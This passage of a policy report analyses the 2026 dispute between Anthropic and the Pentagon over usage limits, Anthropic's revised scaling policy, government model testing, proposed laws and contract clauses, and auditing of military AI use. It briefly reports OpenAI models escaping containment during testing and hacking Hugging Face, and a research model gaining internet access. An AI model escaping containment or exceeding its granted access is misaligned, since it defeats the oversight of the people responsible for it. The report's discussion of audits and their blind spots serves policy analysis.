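The main argument against such conditions is that they are undemocratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Amodei. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Neither Ukrainian nor American voters had any say when Musk refused in 2022 to let Ukraine use Starlink against Russian warships. Another supplier might set conditions that people who admire Anthropic's would hate, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds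 to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical objection that commanders face uncertainty when a vendor they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to sell something is different from running the military. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company supported every lawful national security use except the two it had ruled out. A developer also knows where its product is likely to fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". That knowledge is a good argument for limits on autonomous weapons, at least while the models remain unreliable.

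The argument about surveillance is that the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies may lawfully analyse data they have bought about Americans, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not prevent mass surveillance.

The government's best reply is that Congress should fix outdated laws. A contract is a poor substitute because the public often can't read it and a competitor can agree to weaker terms. The Pentagon can also judge reliability for itself, since it tests models before using them and knows more than Anthropic about the operations they will support.

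Hegseth, not Congress, imposed the "any lawful use" clause, and his department can change many of the rules that determine what is lawful. Removing Anthropic's limits therefore gave more discretion to the executive branch, not to voters, who cannot judge secret programmes. Anthropic's refusal at least made the question public while Congress could still act.

The democratic objection is stronger when the government can't easily buy elsewhere. If there are several good suppliers, one company's condition causes the Pentagon some expense and delay. If there is only one, its condition works almost like a law that no legislature has passed. So the bargaining power that would make a company's limits effective also makes them harder to justify. Anthropic was in between, because the Pentagon could replace Claude but needed months to do it.

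The Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract without blacklisting the company, so even a strong case for democratic control does not explain why blacklisting was necessary. Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon told the California court that ending the contract would not have addressed the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this risk and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to address it.

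## Whether government interest weakens or strengthens AI safety testing and pauses

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new safety framework that no longer committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The same day, Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over its two usage limits, and it risked a blacklisting that week to keep them. Security officials sometimes want more testing and delay because these also affect what foreign governments, criminals and ordinary customers can do with a model, whereas usage limits restrict what the military itself can do.

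### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards, or pause training or release if it could not. It described the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined.

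Even Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. GovAI points out that the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's analysts had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on the difficulty of testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Without clear evidence of danger, the company had little hope of persuading governments or competitors to act, especially in what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate".

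A single company also could not implement some of the safeguards on its own. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the most capable state hackers. Doing so would probably require help from the "national security community". A developer that wants the strictest security may therefore have to work more closely with the government.

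The new policy presents the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It would still delay a highly capable model in two situations:

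- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last only as long as the company believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

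The second commitment resembles the promises in Han and colleagues' model, which bind a developer only if its rival makes the same promise. But nobody would penalise Anthropic for breaking it, and the company would need information that competitors usually keep secret. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### Whether the Pentagon played any part

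*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco) reports that an unnamed source told CNN the change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. Someone close to the company would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. The timing is better evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for the rewrite. He had been pushing for it for about a year, starting well before the dispute over usage limits began in autumn 2025.

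The Pentagon is also not known to have asked for this change. It wanted Anthropic to drop the two usage limits, which the company refused to do. Giving up a different promise would have been a poor way to placate Hegseth.

The government did have an indirect influence. Anthropic had hoped that regulators would eventually hold every developer to similar standards, but by 2026 it no longer expected this to happen soon. Karnofsky says that this disappointment was not new and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. For example, a threshold that would force a company to stop gives its staff a reason to conclude that a model has not reached it.

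GovAI's analysts at first disliked Anthropic's move to a weaker commitment with new reporting, but they came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitment without the reporting. They also argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

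### Safety frameworks and models for classified use

Anthropic's framework does not clearly cover the models the company supplies to the military. It requires risk reports to cover every publicly deployed model, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Claude Gov, the version for government customers, is neither public nor purely internal. Readers could learn a lot about what Claude Gov can do from a report on a similar public model, but not how any changes made for government customers affect its safety.

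As a safeguard, a designated officer at Anthropic reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework. But the company can remove information from the public reports to comply with national security restrictions or a customer's contract. It must hire an outside reviewer only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Even then, it can withhold what the law forbids it to share. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at other times.

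The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude are therefore responsible for most of its testing for classified work. They may well test thoroughly, but the Pentagon is judging whether a model it wants is safe enough to use.

The clearest evidence that military demand weakens safeguards comes from unclassified work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to exempt Pentagon users from guardrails that still apply to their other customers. Some of these exemptions may be harmless, since a filter that stops a teenager from asking about explosives could also hinder a bomb disposal team. But outsiders cannot tell which guardrails the companies removed.

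### How military safety standards compare

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers' risk thresholds fall short of the safety engineering that armed forces normally require. They write that in a democracy, elected bodies and regulators should decide how much risk the public will bear, and engineers can then show whether a particular system stays within that limit in a particular setting.

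Engineers in established safety fields often express such limits as numbers. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A widely used industrial scale allows a safety system a 1 to 10 percent chance of failing when needed at the least demanding level, and a 0.001 to 0.01 percent chance at the strictest. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk for military systems.

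AI developers' frameworks rarely contain numbers like these. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" because developers do not define the phrase or say what probability they would accept. Anthropic's 2026 policy has the same weakness, since it recommends "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one use in one environment. Developers instead test general-purpose models without a specific use in mind, and a model's score on general puzzles does not show whether it can safely help choose targets.

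The strictest level would require extensive testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because a model that failed exactly that often would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials would also have to resemble real operations, and a new version of the model might need a new set.

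This approach suits failures that recur often enough to count, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI models as speculative, but it has since occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

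Their paper argues that safety fell because developers used talk of an arms race with China to justify looser methods and officials accepted those methods, not because of military standards. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models, tested general capabilities instead of building on military safety practice. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Some officials were more careful. Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, for example, did not recommend commercial models for operational use. If the Pentagon applied its own safety engineering rules strictly, its purchases could raise developers' standards.

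### How developers come to accept more risk

Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights. Because those shuttles returned safely, the damage came to seem acceptable.

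The paper identifies four causes of this kind of drift: organisations face pressure to produce, they treat past success as proof of safety, they fail to pass warnings to the people who could act on them, and their overseers lose independence. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for instance, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI developers similarly write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

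Some of Anthropic's revisions fit this account. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter security standard, the company changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it decided its latest model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, the new framework replaced that threshold with a higher one.

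However, Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and it explained the new framework publicly. Deliberate changes that outsiders can criticise are less dangerous than drift that nobody notices. Barkett and colleagues also studied only disasters, so, as they acknowledge, their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Classified work would probably make drift harder to stop, because fewer people could see a warning and fewer outsiders could check how the developer responded.

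### The June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government began to take a larger part in testing on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The National Security Agency would run the benchmark, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review.

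If a model qualifies, the government gets up to 30 days with it before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Just Security reported that Trump had pulled the draft hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

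*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model Mythos 5. A public service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners can shut everyone out.

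The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether this covers answers a model has not yet produced. The administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

The government's motive is also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the intervention as "without any rhyme or reason". The model's capabilities might have genuinely alarmed officials, but the same administration had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, so retaliation is hard to rule out.

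The administration treated OpenAI similarly. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models, under government pressure, only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI had not been feuding with the Pentagon, which suggests that security fears explain at least some of these restrictions.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing regime in practice. In August the White House finalised the framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most developers' employees have no security clearance, so they may not know how the government will judge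 their own work.

These measures show that a government can delay a release even when no statute clearly requires developers to wait. Outsiders can be less sure that it will delay the right models, because they can't see the test.

### Fewer refusals for the military and tighter control for others

The government loosened safeguards for itself and tightened them for other people within a few months.

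| Date in 2026 | What the government wanted | Who was affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–February | "Any lawful use" clauses and, in a proposal to OpenAI, "minimal refusal rates" | The US military, which would face fewer limits |
| June | No foreign access to Claude Fable 5 | Foreigners and, in practice, the public |
| June | A limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Customers the government had not vetted |
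| September | US review before British testing | The UK AI Security Institute |

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from a British government institute that tests advanced AI until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A government's concern about security can therefore also delay safety testing.

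Government interest did not end British safety testing. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. The result supported OpenAI's rating of the models' cyber capabilities as critical. Outsiders could read it, unlike the results of a classified benchmark.

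The independence of the American testers is more doubtful. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This resembles the loss of independent oversight that Barkett and colleagues describe.

The desire for an advantage over rivals can explain all these demands. As realists would expect, a government with that aim will want the best models for its own forces and will try to keep them from anyone who might use them against it. The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it was reliable enough to control weapons or whether an agency might use it to watch Americans. Government testing can therefore reinforce a developer's rules against misuse by outsiders without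 supporting its limits on government use.

### Developers ask for binding limits

By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for rules that would bind their competitors too. Earlier that year, the chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported.

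These calls follow from the argument Anthropic made when it dropped its pause commitment. They also suit the leading companies, which could lose less from a rule that slowed everyone than from slowing down alone. Axios reported that Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Companies may also want published rules because they prefer them to sudden orders from the Commerce Department.

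OpenAI did pause without such a rule. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. An eleven-day pause to fix containment is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one, but it shows that competition does not prevent every delay. An accident gives managers a specific problem to solve, whereas Anthropic's old thresholds depended on ambiguous tests.

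### Separating commercial rivalry, China and military purchasing

Commercial rivalry is the best-supported outside cause of Anthropic's decision. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky says some of those competitors would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, mutual promises would not be enough, because these companies would not want to make them. Neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky named the competitors, so it is unclear from their accounts whether Anthropic was more worried about American or Chinese companies.

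Rivalry with China affected government testing more directly by helping to stop the May draft of the executive order. But American companies also wanted a shorter review for commercial reasons, and the two motives are hard to separate when a company argues that delaying its product would help China. The rivalry can also justify tighter controls. Officials may restrict American models to keep dangerous capabilities out of Chinese hands, although Stratfor's analysts warn that this could help Chinese developers sell theirs.

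Military purchasing clearly affected usage limits and the guardrails for Pentagon users. There is no public evidence that it changed Anthropic's pause commitment or its capability thresholds. It might still have a slower effect, because a company with large defence contracts has more to lose by delaying its next model.

Comparing developers could help separate these causes. GovAI counts eleven other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. If those without defence contracts weaken their commitments as much as the Pentagon's suppliers do, military purchasing is probably not the main cause.

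## Proposals to make AI developers' limits last

In late 2026, AI companies asked for binding rules, mostly on how fast to build more capable models. Members of Congress had meanwhile drafted bills on the two uses that Anthropic tried to forbid, autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Other proposals would change suppliers' contracts, the computers their models run on, or international law.

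### Laws that bind the Pentagon

If Congress forbids the Pentagon to use AI for a particular purpose, the Pentagon can't avoid the ban by changing suppliers. An "any lawful use" clause would also no longer allow that use, because it would be unlawful.

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | Ban AI for launching nuclear weapons, for tracking people in the US without an individual legal basis, and for lethal force without human judgment | Referred to committee |
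| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed, June) | Similar bans with a broad legal exception on surveillance, plus reviews of weapons and AI systems | The Senate committee's defence bill largely follows it |
| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | Set safety duties for weapon systems that use AI to recommend or attack targets | Referred to committee |
| House defence bill | Tell the Pentagon to update its own policy | Passed the House in July |

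The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That seems to cover data bought from brokers. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The ban would be strong if this exempts only what a law specifically authorises, but it would add very little if this exempts anything that no law forbids, since agencies may already buy and analyse such data.

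Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* has no such exception. It lets the secretary waive only the ban on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time, after certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon makes errors no more often than trained people doing the same job. The limit on weapons could therefore loosen as the technology improves, while the limit on surveillance would stay. Amodei's two objections differed in much the same way.

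Slotkin expected the Senate's defence bill to include her text, and told NOTUS that including it would show agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee instead approved a bill that drew mainly on proposals by Coons and Reed. The approved text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

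The committee would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already uses the phrase "appropriate levels" without clearly defining it. Coons and Reed distinguish two levels by how dangerous a failure would be rather than by what the operator has to do. The committee's version would also require supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it chose targets.

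Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the reviews and incident reports would help the military use AI safely without losing trust in it (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). Critics doubt that anyone would enforce them. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that without ways to hold people accountable, human oversight could be "ceremonial". The Pentagon's testing office would have to check these systems just as the administration proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Under the Coons-Reed bill, each approval would last three years and extend to "substantially similar" variants, although developers now release new models every few months.

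The bill would require a yearly report to Congress. If one of those reports recorded that the Pentagon had delayed or changed a weapon because it failed a review, that would be good evidence that the law was working.

The Senate's wording may not survive. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, and that version defers much more to the Pentagon. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law already in force gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. Slotkin's bill would hold some uses of AI to the directive's 2023 version, which it cites by date.

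### Protecting a supplier that refuses

A ban on certain uses would not stop officials from punishing a company for refusing others. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed amending the Defense Production Act to bar agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let them use high-risk technology in harmful ways. The amendment failed in committee, as Nextgov reported in *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

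Four technology trade associations made the commercial case for such protection in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk, and the military would then have fewer good suppliers.

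It is hard to prove why officials acted, because a government must be able to drop a supplier it distrusts and can nearly always describe a refusal as a sign of unreliability. Instead of banning bad motives, Congress could narrow the 2018 Act under which the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read that law as aimed at hostile states and not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Writing her reading into the Act would protect suppliers more than a ban on bad motives, because a court could apply it without having to determine the secretary's motives.

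States can soften a federal penalty a little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to decide for itself whether to buy from a company that the federal government has designated a risk, Newsday reported. If protection works, the next company that rejects a Pentagon term should lose that contract but keep its other federal business.

### Government drafts that would remove suppliers' limits

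On 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. According to Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, it would have required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose for the length of the contract. The clause would have barred suppliers from refusing to produce an answer because of their own discretionary policies, but would not have required them to retrain a model. Suppliers might therefore have been able to keep refusals trained into a model, but probably not filters that enforced company policy.

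Defenders of such a clause would say that agencies need to know what they are buying and that elected officials should decide how to use it. But the GSA soon conceded that its draft went further than it needed. After companies objected, it published a revision in June that limits the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract. The revision also gives suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the agency ends a contract for breaching its rules on political bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Comments on the revision were due in early August. If the final clause keeps the narrower licence, suppliers will still be able to set limits in civilian contracts. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" continues to apply at the Pentagon.

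Both defence bills might also weaken suppliers through their rules on software or technical data. The House committee voted to give the Pentagon broad rights in contractors' software and technical data unless a contractor shows that it needs narrower ones, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. Supporters mainly want soldiers to be able to repair their own equipment. It is unclear whether the House rule would cover the weights of a commercial AI model, but a customer with the right to modify those weights could remove limits that the developer had trained in.

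### A floor that every supplier shares

If all capable developers agreed to refuse the same use, the Pentagon could not switch to a competitor that allowed it. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even when their motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped accepting court-appointed cases until the city paid them more.

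AI companies that refused to supply autonomous weapons would not be asking for more money, so a court might be more lenient with them, but few general counsels would want their company to be the first to test this. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a statute, just as they lobbied together against the GSA's first draft. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the companies would need help from the government whose demands they want to resist.

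Secrecy makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier illustration, a company that cheated gained 7, so the penalty had to exceed 7. If the contract is classified and others have a one in four chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed 28, more than twice the value of the contract.

The democratic objection to Anthropic's limits would also apply fully, because the Pentagon would have no other supplier. Having the Pentagon set the same minimum limits for all suppliers avoids both problems. OpenAI asked for something close to this when it urged the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every laboratory. The clearest sign of success would be a single published set of limits, with confirmation from the Pentagon that all its suppliers' classified contracts include them.

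### One clause and a change of policy

A supplier acting alone can still write its limits so that they are harder to wear down. Consider an invented clause in a two-year contract signed on 1 March 2027:

1. The customer may use the model for any purpose lawful under the statutes and Department policies in force on the date of signing, unless a later rule is stricter.
2. The customer may not use the model to attack people unless a trained operator has approved each attack.
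3. An auditor with a security clearance, whom both sides choose, may inspect the records of use twice a year.
4. Either side may end the contract on 180 days' notice, and the supplier will keep the model running unchanged until then.

In July 2027 a new directive allows some attacks without individual approval. The clause still holds because its first term refers to the old policy and its second would apply even if no law or policy required approval. A clause that deferred to "applicable Department policy" would have become weaker the same day.

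The Department's lawyers then advise that striking a list of 40 people counts as one attack. An operator approves the list in two minutes, or three seconds per person. The auditor can report this, but the clause does not define an attack or specify how carefully the operator must review the list, so the Department can avoid the limit by reinterpreting it. A better draft would require a separate decision about each target and a record of what the operator saw.

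If the supplier objects to a use and the Department disagrees, standard federal contracts for commercial products require the supplier to keep working during the dispute, so it could not switch the model off. The 2025 Pentagon agreements were a more flexible type that let both sides negotiate such terms. Under the invented clause, the supplier gives notice and the disputed use continues for up to 180 days. After that, the Department can bypass the limit by buying another company's model. It can also designate the supplier a risk, which no contract term can prevent. If neither side ends the contract, it expires in March 2029 and the Department can offer a new one on its new terms.

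So fixing the legal standard at signing delays the weakening of a developer's limits. The delay can be very useful, because a secretary who wants a new use has to ask for an amendment, which gives the supplier a clear occasion to refuse. But fixing the standard also makes the rules more complex for the military, since with eight suppliers and eight signing dates, officers might have to follow eight versions at once.

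An orderly exit with a guaranteed notice period would help both sides. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the Pentagon's doubt about whether Claude would work when needed, and guaranteed notice would weaken that argument. Commanders would also have less to fear from a supplier's refusal, so the government would be less likely to respond with compulsion. The drawback is that the supplier has to tolerate a use it considers wrong for another six months. These terms would be working if an auditor found a breach and the Department corrected it without ending the contract.

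### Who runs the model, and what an outsider could check

A supplier that hosts its own model can see and block forbidden requests, as SpaceX did with Starlink and as OpenAI says it can do in its Pentagon work. One reason to keep developers involved, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal, is that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' choices determine what happens.

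But a supplier that can block a forbidden request can also block a legitimate one during a battle. Constantin reported that a presidential memo in June forbade vendors to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on unless the government approved. An update to a filter could easily count as a modification, in which case a supplier might keep formal control but need the government's permission to use it.

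One compromise would be a two-key system, in which the supplier and the military would both have to approve any change to the model or its filters. This would prevent the supplier from sabotaging an operation and the military from quietly removing a safeguard. An inspector can confirm which version is running by comparing its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the version both sides approved. This check reveals nothing about military operations, much as inspectors at chemical plants can check a declaration without learning every trade secret. However, requiring joint approval would slow down urgent changes, including repairs to a filter that was blocking legitimate work.

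A matching hash does not show what people use the model for, so an auditor also has to read records of use. If an auditor reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random, and one session in a thousand is forbidden surveillance, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If a forbidden strike involves only 50 sessions in a million, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Random audits are therefore better at detecting mass surveillance, which needs many requests, than a rare decision to kill. An agency could still split surveillance into steps that each look harmless.

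The government may also deny suppliers access to the records. The GSA's March draft called for "eyes off" handling of government data, with human review only when strictly necessary. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create new reporting duties for large AI contractors. The bill could help the Pentagon learn more about its suppliers, but the problem with usage limits is that outsiders can't see enough of what the Pentagon does. It would be a real improvement if an independent auditor issued an unclassified statement each year giving the number of sessions checked and breaches found.

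### Talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty would help a reluctant supplier by making the work it refuses unlawful for the customer, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical companies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers. Their expert group has been drafting text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would regulate others. Its mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

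Nothing adopted at that conference could have taken effect by the end of the year, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it. So the Pentagon's suppliers cannot yet cite a treaty on autonomous weapons.

In late 2025 more than 150 states voted in the UN General Assembly to press for completing the text as a basis for negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against. The expert group works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned landmines in 1997, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Suppliers could expect little help from a treaty until a country that makes these weapons and has resisted binding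 rules agreed to negotiate.

These talks do not cover domestic surveillance at all.

### If a European developer refused

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European laboratory that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, because it would have no regulator to appeal to and no designation to challenge.

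European governments could still shut out a laboratory that insisted on its limits. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement allows a government to exclude a bidder that it considers too unreliable for national security, and to rely on secret evidence. A government could also make "any lawful use" a condition of the contract, as long as it treated bidders equally and the condition was proportionate, and a laboratory that refused the condition would lose the tender.

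The penalty would probably be narrower than Anthropic's. The directive covers exclusion from particular tenders and lets a rejected bidder ask a national court or review body to examine the decision. It does not let a minister forbid other companies from doing business with the laboratory. A government can sometimes avoid the directive by invoking its essential security interests, although the EU's Court of Justice interprets that exception narrowly. Governments also have compulsory powers, such as France's power to requisition goods and services in an emergency.

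No European government has publicly tested these rules against an AI developer that refused a military use. If a developer lost one defence tender because of its limits and then won other work from the same government, that would suggest that Europe's rules make refusal less risky for developers.
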